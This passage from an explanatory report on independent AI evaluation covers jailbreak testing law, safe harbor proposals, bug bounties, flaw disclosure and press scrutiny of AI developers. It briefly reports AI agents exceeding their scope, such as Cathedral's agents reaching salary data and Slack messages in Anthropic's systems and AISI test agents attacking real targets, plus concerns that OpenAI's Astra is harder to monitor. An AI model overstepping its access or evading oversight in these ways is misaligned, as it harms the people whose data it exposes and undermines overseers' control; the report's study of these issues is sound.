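| Running a script through a ChatGPT subscription | Breach | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
| Jailbreaking a model without permission | Usually a breach | Unsettled, but probably a weak claim | Probably does not apply, on the Register's reasoning |
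| Opening a new account after a ban | Breach of Anthropic's policy | Real risk, especially after a warning letter | Unclear |
| Getting past a login to reach internal files | Breach unless the company allows it | Applies unless the company allows it | Could apply |

### How social media companies treated researchers

Social media companies have had similar disputes for longer. In 2020 researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. That October, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the project stop because its terms banned automated data collection. The researchers refused. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools and disrupted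 other work.

Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the agreement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook admitted that the agreement had not forced it to disable the accounts. It never needed to sue, because it could do the researchers serious harm by closing their accounts.

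The extension collected data from people who had agreed to share what they saw, so the researchers did not depend entirely on what Facebook chose to release. Users could similarly donate their chatbot conversations to AI researchers. These conversations would show how the model behaves in ordinary use, but they would rarely show how well its safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group which had published reports that hate speech was flourishing on the platform after Elon Musk bought it. X accused the group of collecting posts in breach of the platform's terms and using another organization's login to reach data held by an analytics company. It sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost.

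In March 2024 a federal judge in California threw out the case, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech. The claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act failed because X had not shown a loss related to harm to computers or data, which is the kind the Act covers. The judge used a California law against lawsuits that punish speech on public issues to dismiss the contract claim. X wanted compensation for advertisers' reaction to the reports but had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove the reports false. X appealed.

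An AI developer that sued over customers lost to an accurate critical report would face the same objection, at least before a judge who agreed with this one. But the ruling helps researchers less if the developer asks only for an order to stop the testing, or sues in a state with weaker protection for speech. Even a researcher who wins may spend months defending the case, and a university may decide beforehand that the project is not worth it.

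European law gives some researchers a right to data, which is stronger than a legal defense. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers the data they need to study risks to society, including non-public data. A national regulator can approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it cannot simply refuse. A separate provision covers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

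According to Davidson and colleagues, it was unclear in January 2026 whether language models fell under this law. An AI feature built into a large social network is easier to bring under the law than a standalone chatbot. Even where the law applies, Article 40 mainly gives researchers a right to receive data. That could help them study how people use a model and what harm follows, but it does not give them permission to jailbreak one.

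### Cathedral and the limits of good faith

The researcher in these examples touches only the product and her own account. The people in an October 2026 dispute went much further. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and administration, not through Claude. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

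Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws and pays for useful reports. It said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. It also notified the software vendors and did not name them publicly.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems that held some business contacts and basic account records, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, failing to follow all the program's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*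 (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The Washington Post*.

The rules that Anthropic published in May 2026, which it may have revised before October, required researchers to stop once they had done the minimum needed to prove that a flaw existed. Researchers could not read or use communications or other stored information except by accident, could not keep any of it, and had to report whatever they had seen. Under these rules, finding a route to the payroll system was acceptable, but reading through salaries and Slack messages is hard to defend unless it was inadvertent. Cathedral could fairly reply that stopping at the first flaw would have understated how far an attacker could get, but the rules gave privacy priority over demonstrating the full extent of a security problem.

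AI agents make the boundary harder to respect because an agent may open many files before anyone notices. This does not excuse the people who launch an agent, but it is a reason to restrict agents before a test begins. The UK's AISI learned a similar lesson when its test agents attacked real targets.

Cathedral had a commercial motive. It sells AI security tools, had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies and gained publicity from breaking into a famous target. Such motives are normal in security research and do not make a finding false. Anthropic had been embarrassed and had an obvious interest in shifting attention from its own security to Cathedral's conduct. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software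 better.

His opinion supports the value of the finding, but does not settle whether Cathedral looked at more than it needed to. An independent reviewer would need the agents' logs and Anthropic's own records to decide that. The May rules left the decision to Anthropic, which promised not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith but kept "final and sole discretion" over who had done so.

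## Proposals for a safe harbor for independent evaluation

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbor, which protects them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor, which protects them from account suspensions. Either one alone has limited value, because a company can promise not to sue a researcher and then close her account.

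### What the 2024 proposal asks of each side

Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It treats such research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives conflicting terms of service for that research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that she acted in good faith.

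Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and restores any that it penalizes by mistake. It also runs an access program with independent review of applications. It must not limit research on the grounds that the results could hurt its interests.

Proposed safe harbors require researchers to test only the systems the rules cover, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would be illegal. Researchers must not disrupt the service, and if they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. In exchange, they can investigate any behavior the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation, which security programs usually leave out.

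Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for the legal safe harbor is that the company not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith. If a dispute reached court, the researcher would have to show that she had followed the rules. The technical safe harbor needs faster decisions, so they suggest that universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. Meta has similarly used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on social media data.

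A company that did not want to share this power could let researchers appeal suspensions instead. Longpre and colleagues sketch a process that combines registration with appeals:

1. The researcher registers her name, API key, institution, topic and timeline, and lists the sensitive subjects on which she expects to break the usage policy.
2. If the company's software flags her account, staff look for it in the register. They can suspend an account that is not there.
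3. If the account is registered, they check whether the institution is a recognized one, whether the violations match her plan and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and explain why to her institution or supervisor.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

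The legal safe harbor covers only civil claims by the company that offers it. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in some places, even for research, and a company cannot waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues want governments to protect responsible testing of this kind, either by statute or through a prosecution policy like the Justice Department's.

### The security practice it borrows from

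Software companies worked out similar arrangements with hackers over several decades. A company publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy that names the systems people may test and the methods they may use. The policy authorizes this testing in advance, which removes the basis for most claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the researcher publishes after an agreed delay.

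GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy. It gives researchers a limited exemption from its other site policies and shares a researcher's name with an affected third party only if she agrees in writing.

However, bug bounties can come with stricter confidentiality, and legal scholars have found that their nondisclosure agreements are weakening the older expectation that researchers may eventually publish, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The paper describes an alternative, the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and then published advisories. Under that system, no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

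This practice doesn't fully suit AI flaws. A software bug often has a specific fix, whereas a jailbreak may work in slightly different forms on several companies' models. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to work in software security testing, said that AI had no comparable rules about whom to tell and when. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that a flaw in a model's API also affects the businesses that build on that API, and that it was unclear whether researchers should notify them too.

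### What companies offered in 2024 and what they offer now

In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies' policies in early 2024 and found that none fully protected independent safety research. Several protected security research, such as finding a way into another user's account, but not research into what their models would say.

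An open letter accompanied the proposal in March 2024. ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reported that the letter called on Meta, OpenAI, Google and others to allow safety testing, and that its signatories included academics, journalists, lawyers and creative professionals. More than 350 people eventually signed, according to Stanford HAI.

OpenAI made the clearest concession. In late January 2024, before the letter appeared, it extended its safe harbor to some academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. The boundaries remained vague. Longpre and colleagues asked about exemptions from OpenAI's usage policy at the email address it gave for research questions, but got no reply. After the paper came out, Anthropic launched a bounty for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous requests, though the timing does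 not show that the paper or letter prompted it.

The table compares the 2024 survey with the programs that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026. They left out Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney, and the 2024 survey did not include xAI.

| Company | Early 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for security and some academic safety research; appeals against suspensions | Bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, by acceptance and under a nondisclosure agreement |
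| Anthropic | Safe harbor for security research, with good faith at its sole discretion | Similar weapons bounty; separate open program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| Google | Bounty for security flaws | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure program; feedback buttons in the product |
| Meta | Safe harbor for security research, with good faith at its sole discretion | Jailbreaks excluded |
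| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | – | Jailbreaks excluded; an email address for safety reports |
| Cohere | Stress tests allowed if researchers reported the results, but no explicit legal promise | – |
| Inflection and Midjourney | No safe harbor, but appeals against suspensions | – |

The newer programs offer money and a way to report certain flaws, but they fall well short of the 2024 proposal. The weapons bounties accept only researchers the company has approved, and participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. For someone who wants to check a safety claim publicly, such a program could be worse than no agreement.

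Anthropic's cyber program is much closer to traditional security practice. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers, though the program does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over the model's hacking abilities within days of its launch. Their explanation is plausible because Anthropic did not extend the same terms to jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, where the danger is at least as great.

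Google argues that disclosure programs are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback tools, they could report a single bad answer but found nowhere to describe a method of attack. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon and received only an automated response.

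Both writers test models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they would benefit from better channels and have reason to stress the failures. But the written exclusions and confidentiality terms support their main complaint.

### One report for many companies

The 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", which Longpre also co-wrote, extended the proposal from protecting researchers to handling the flaws they find. More than 30 researchers backed it, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Its three recommendations, as described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), are that researchers fill in a standard flaw report and follow good-faith rules, that companies offer legal and technical safe harbors, and that a "Disclosure Coordination Center" pass reports to every affected developer and track the response.

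The center would address a problem that no single company's safe harbor can solve. Flaws often transfer between models built in similar ways or trained on similar data, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed. She also needs each developer's permission to check whether its model has the flaw.

A working version of the reporting system appeared in July 2026, when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The open-source tool turns one submission into a report for developers, security bodies and incident databases. The researchers had compared 12 existing systems and concluded that notifying a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. Their form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. It starts with a question about child sexual abuse material and directs people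 to the authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime.

At its launch FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but this did not commit them to accepting or answering reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would also grade the severity of jailbreaks, set a limited period of secrecy, pay bounties with developers' money and publish how long each company took to fix its models. Independent grading would matter because developers currently grade reports about their own products, often by criteria they do not publish.

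### HackerOne's safe harbor

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty and disclosure programs for other organizations, published a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the organization owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026).

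HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains how the text should work in practice. It covers research into how AI systems behave, including safety bypasses and unintended outputs. Conventional security research falls under a separate HackerOne safe harbor, and a company can adopt either or both. A company may not decide alone that someone acted in bad faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. This improves on "sole discretion", but it does not name anyone to settle a dispute if the two sides interpret those practices differently.

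Adopting the text also does not change which systems a company's program covers, so a developer could display the safe harbor badge and still leave its main chatbot out of scope. HackerOne does not list protection from account suspension among the commitments, so the text is mainly a legal safe harbor.

HackerOne's announcement did not name any developer that had adopted the framework, and neither did CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Companies have to opt in to the AI text separately, so Anthropic's use of HackerOne for security reports is not evidence that it adopted the framework. Anthropic's May 2026 rules also kept sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which is inconsistent with adoption. HackerOne offers the framework to its own customers, and OpenAI has run its bounty on a competing platform, Bugcrowd.

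### The EU Code of Practice and US bills

The European Union's Code of Practice contains the strongest commitment. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, which corresponds to both kinds of safe harbor. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

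The commitment has two large gaps. First, the Code is voluntary, though it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Meta refused to sign it. Second, the protection comes with access that companies grant to evaluators who meet the companies' published criteria, so it may not help a researcher who uses an ordinary account.

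Bills in the US Congress focus more on reporting AI flaws than on protecting the people who report them. In June 2026, Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Her revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support voluntary reports, build a national database of AI flaws and help develop norms for when to publish them. The text defines flaws broadly enough to include bias, but it would not stop a company from suing or suspending someone who reports one.

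The AI security section of Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would protect AI companies that serve the federal government from lawsuits for sharing information about foreign threats with the government or one another. Academics and civil society groups could report incidents to NIST, but the bill has no safe harbor for the testing that uncovered them. The bill would also open a secure test site to qualified independent experts and would limit what they could publish, in order to protect classified or proprietary information.

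A draft defense provision comes slightly closer to a safe harbor. Under the provision, a person who reports an AI incident in good faith should not face "adverse contract action" for that report alone, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. This might reassure a military contractor, but it would do little for an academic who has no military contract.

### A professor, an anonymous user and a rival

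Suppose a professor tests whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to people with foreign-sounding names by sending it thousands of scripted prompts in which only the name changes. The 2024 proposal suits her well because she can register her university and plan, her results endanger nobody, and a company could not object that the study might embarrass it. A program limited to security flaws or weapons would not cover her, and the Justice Department's policy might not either. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the 2024 workshop that legal protections need to cover bias and discrimination explicitly.

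The usual 90-day delay before publication makes less sense for a researcher who finds that a chatbot is biased. Secrecy protects users from attackers while a company fixes a security flaw, but publishing evidence of bias doesn't expose users to that danger. A sensible policy would let her publish at once, or perhaps after giving the company a few days to correct mistakes.

Suppose an anonymous user discovers a jailbreak that works on almost any request and posts it on social media. He loses the legal safe harbor because he gave the company no chance to fix the flaw. If he had reported it first, his anonymity would not disqualify him, since legal protection under the proposal depends on researchers' conduct rather than their identity. But he would have to identify himself to use that protection in court, and he would have to give his name and institution to register for the technical safe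 harbor.

The case is harder if the researcher reported the jailbreak and heard nothing for 90 days, except perhaps an automated reply. Publishing the full prompt could still help people build weapons, even if the company deserves the embarrassment. The best compromise would let the researcher announce that the jailbreak exists and what kinds of requests it affects, while a coordinating body kept the prompt and warned other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar terms for nondisclosure agreements, which would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed.

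Finally, suppose a competing developer sends a model millions of questions, calls this a safety evaluation and uses the answers to train its own model. This would not qualify as good-faith research, because researchers must use what they learn primarily to improve safety or security. Warner's bill treats the extraction of a model's capabilities by foreign entities as a threat that warrants information sharing. Records of the prompts would often reveal the pretext, because they would show mostly ordinary requests rather than the harmful ones needed to test safeguards.

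A rival that runs a real safety test and reports the findings should probably qualify, even if it welcomes them. A university lab that takes money from one developer and tests another is a harder case. Longpre and colleagues sketch a registration form that covers affiliations but not funding. Adding a question about funding would let reviewers see the conflict without automatically excluding the lab.

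### Misuse, vetting and gatekeeping

Companies may fear that criminals will abuse a safe harbor. The standard reply is that it protects only people who obey the law and follow the disclosure rules, and that someone can check this afterwards. A criminal who claims to be doing research would have to produce a registered plan and a record of reporting flaws.

This reply works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions. If a company leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates, the user may get dangerous information, and a later finding of bad faith will not undo that. Registration only reduces the risk, because someone could steal a registered researcher's key. A company could keep its strongest filters on such accounts and pause the most dangerous tests during a review. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller response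 to counterarguments and more evidence about its effects on misuse.

Vetting also costs money. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) reported that many of the flaws people sent to companies were of little general importance, such as one model being tricked by a hard-to-guess series of questions. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, and in what areas.

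Registration is most useful here because it limits how many cases staff must examine. Suppose a company suspends 100,000 accounts a month and 5% of the users say they were doing research. Reviewing those 5,000 claims at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours. If only 200 of the accounts belong to registered researchers, checking them takes 100 hours. Universities would do some of the earlier vetting, although they would need staff for it too.

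Lists of recognized institutions make vetting manageable, but a company could use them to keep critics out by recognizing a few friendly universities and ignoring the rest. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and other resources with researchers, help choose the institutions. They also want the list to include nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Masakhane. Involving the program would weaken the companies' control, but the program relies partly on credits that AI developers donate.

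Making institutions responsible for misuse could create another barrier, because a university that might lose its access over one careless student has a reason to approve only mild projects. Independent researchers would still need a sponsor, and many skilled jailbreakers have no university affiliation. Stanford HAI says lawmakers should require safe harbors if companies will not adopt them. A law could also set the criteria for recognizing institutions, so that a developer could not reject one merely for being critical.

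### What researchers would still lack

A safe harbor would let more people test the public product, but it would not show them what is inside the company. It could raise the chance that someone checks and the chance that they are free to publish, both of which are part of the earlier condition for when withholding a bad result benefits a company. Suppose the chance that someone checks rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the chance that they are free to publish rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the chance of seeing the problem stays at 0.5. The chance of exposure, *p*, then rises from 0.15 to 0.28, above the example's break-even point of 0.2.

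For a claim about unreleased models or internal procedures, the chance of seeing the problem might be only 0.1. With the same safe harbor, *p* would then be 0.056, far too low to deter the company. Longpre and colleagues regard their proposal as a precondition for earlier, deeper and subsidized access, not a substitute for it.

A safe harbor also does not fund the API credits, experts or months of work that a careful study can require. Unpaid programs favor people who earn a salary elsewhere, and bounties reward reports of the flaws a company wants to hear about, so a researcher who spends a year measuring bias may find no bounty that covers it.

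Permission to publish also does not make anyone pay attention. A company can accept a report, dispute the severity of the problem and leave the model unchanged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it might prefer not to reply at all, in part because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. The researcher may then need a journalist, a campaign group or a regulator to take up the finding.

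## Journalists, campaign groups and company insiders

Journalists and campaign groups rarely have an agreement with the developer they investigate, so contracts don't usually limit what they publish, but the company doesn't have to show them anything. They rely on leaks, lawsuits, official filings and comparisons between the company's promises and its other documents.

### How unpublished information gets out

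Leaks can reveal company decisions that testing a model cannot. Former OpenAI employees, for instance, have alleged that the company deployed GPT-4 in India prematurely and against its own safety procedures. But when a reporter protects a source's identity, it is harder for readers to judge the source's motives.

Lawsuits can put named people's accounts on the public record. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which he helped found and now competes with through his own company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about his role in company practices. Because Markov gave his name, readers could take into account that he had since moved to Anthropic, another competitor.

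Official filings help a reporter work out who controls a developer, but they rarely contain the results of safety tests. US nonprofits' tax returns are public, and companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their governance and business risks.

Lawmakers can also ask questions in public, though a letter, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to hand anything over. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the security incidents it had disclosed in July. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply did not include the logs, but he thought it still revealed significant security errors, such as poor isolation of the test environment.

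AI agents that act on the internet may leave evidence on other people's computers. Researchers investigated the hijacking of a German website that OpenAI's agents may have used to coordinate with one another. They suggested that OpenAI had known about the hijacking by June, and in a September letter Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had not disclosed it. This is one of the few cases in which an AI risk spread beyond the company's own systems.

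### The exit agreements at OpenAI

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned in the same week. On May 17 Kelsey Piper of Vox explained why former employees were saying so little about the company. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. According to passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In an extract on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Piper describes this equity as likely to be worth millions of dollars.

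The threat started with paperwork that employees signed when they joined, which required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or forfeit their equity. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, so recruits had little reason to expect it to include a lifetime ban on criticism.

Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper could check the last claim. Her second story, on May 22, drew on hundreds of leaked documents. Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed some that contained the provisions for taking back equity, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Business Insider dates one document with Altman's signature to April 2023.

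The signatures made it hard to believe that senior management had nothing to do with the policy, though they do not prove that Altman had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. Piper also found that some departing employees had only seven days to decide whether to sign. When one of them refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it.

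On the day of the second story, Altman, Kwon and another executive answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On May 23, six days after Piper's first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the ban on criticism from its exit contract and released most former staff from it, except where the ban bound both sides.

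Piper had documents that any reader could understand, and OpenAI's employees had money at stake. The company could also fix the problem without delaying a product. A reporter who learns that a safety test was too weak is unlikely to have all these advantages.

### Comparing promises with documents

Campaign groups can check some promises without leaked information. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's own publications to make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, although ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework let the company dispute it.

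A deadline leaves less room for dispute about whether a company has kept a promise. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed.

The group also worked with another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, on "The OpenAI Files", a collection published in June 2025. The two nonprofits used legal documents, media coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture, according to Nolan (2025). A collection like this makes scattered evidence easier to find, but it can repeat mistakes in the original reporting.

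Checks of this kind may encourage companies to promise less, because a developer can break a commitment to test every model for at least 20 days far more easily than a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

### Where reporting runs into technical questions

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and the newspaper did not withdraw its story. TNW repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. Nobody disputed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The reporting did not establish whether the assessments had become better or worse.

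The design of OpenAI's Astra model posed a similar problem. The Information reported on September 1 that a technique behind the model had raised security concerns. In his September 9 letter, Blumenthal asked how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" changes would affect oversight of the model's reasoning, and said OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor. Journalists can learn from sources that such a technique exists and that staff are worried about it, but measuring how much harder it makes monitoring requires testing the model and reading its raw reasoning.

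General warnings from insiders are even harder to check. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathized with people who warn about problems in advance, but said that the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying".

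Jacob Coxon's warning had more effect. In September 2026, while he was a researcher at Anthropic, he said publicly that he feared AI could escape human control, and US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). He left the company that month, and the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a hearing on AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His experience is a good reason to take him seriously, but nobody can confirm a forecast the way they can confirm a signed contract.

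### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought two subpoenas from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety nonprofit that supported California's SB 53. One was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin himself, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025).

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. It asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any communications with him or with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to recruit Zuckerberg for a bid to take over OpenAI. Calvin replied that no such documents existed, according to a news report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*.

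Kwon defended the subpoenas as a way to find out whether OpenAI's critics had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to align it with other standards.

OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a campaign group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. A company in a lawsuit can fairly ask whether its opponent is behind a brief supporting his side, and the public benefits from knowing who funds a campaign group, but this subpoena went much further. Johnston said he would have been happy to tell OpenAI that Musk did not fund him.

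Communications with former employees could reveal who had criticized OpenAI in confidence, so a demand for them may discourage sources even if a court later narrows it. A small nonprofit also has to pay a lawyer to respond, or find one who will work for free.

### Who pays for reporting and advocacy

OpenAI has licensing deals with several news publishers, including the *Financial Times* and Vox Media. It announced the Vox Media deal on May 29, 2024, a week after Piper's second story. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI, which gives it the opposite interest. The *Financial Times* story about the Preparedness team shows that a deal does not rule out critical coverage, but readers cannot know which stories editors decided not to pursue.

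Donors with strong views on AI also support journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, has received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Companies and their executives pay for advocacy too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has backed Leading the Future, a political group that favors lighter regulation. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

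Funding matters less when a group publishes its evidence. The text of a leaked contract is the same whoever paid for the investigation, although the funder may have influenced which company the reporter investigated. Readers have more reason to ask about funding when they have to trust an expert's judgment or an anonymous source.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which investigated the attack from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

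OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publicly describe the information or what the three had done with it.

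The researchers had given their account in a four-page letter on October 8. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The table adds what each researcher has said individually.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's response |
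|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR (told to him verbally, not in writing) | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it |
| Balesni | – | All three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests |

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter also said Balesni's job included working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

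Two weeks later the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

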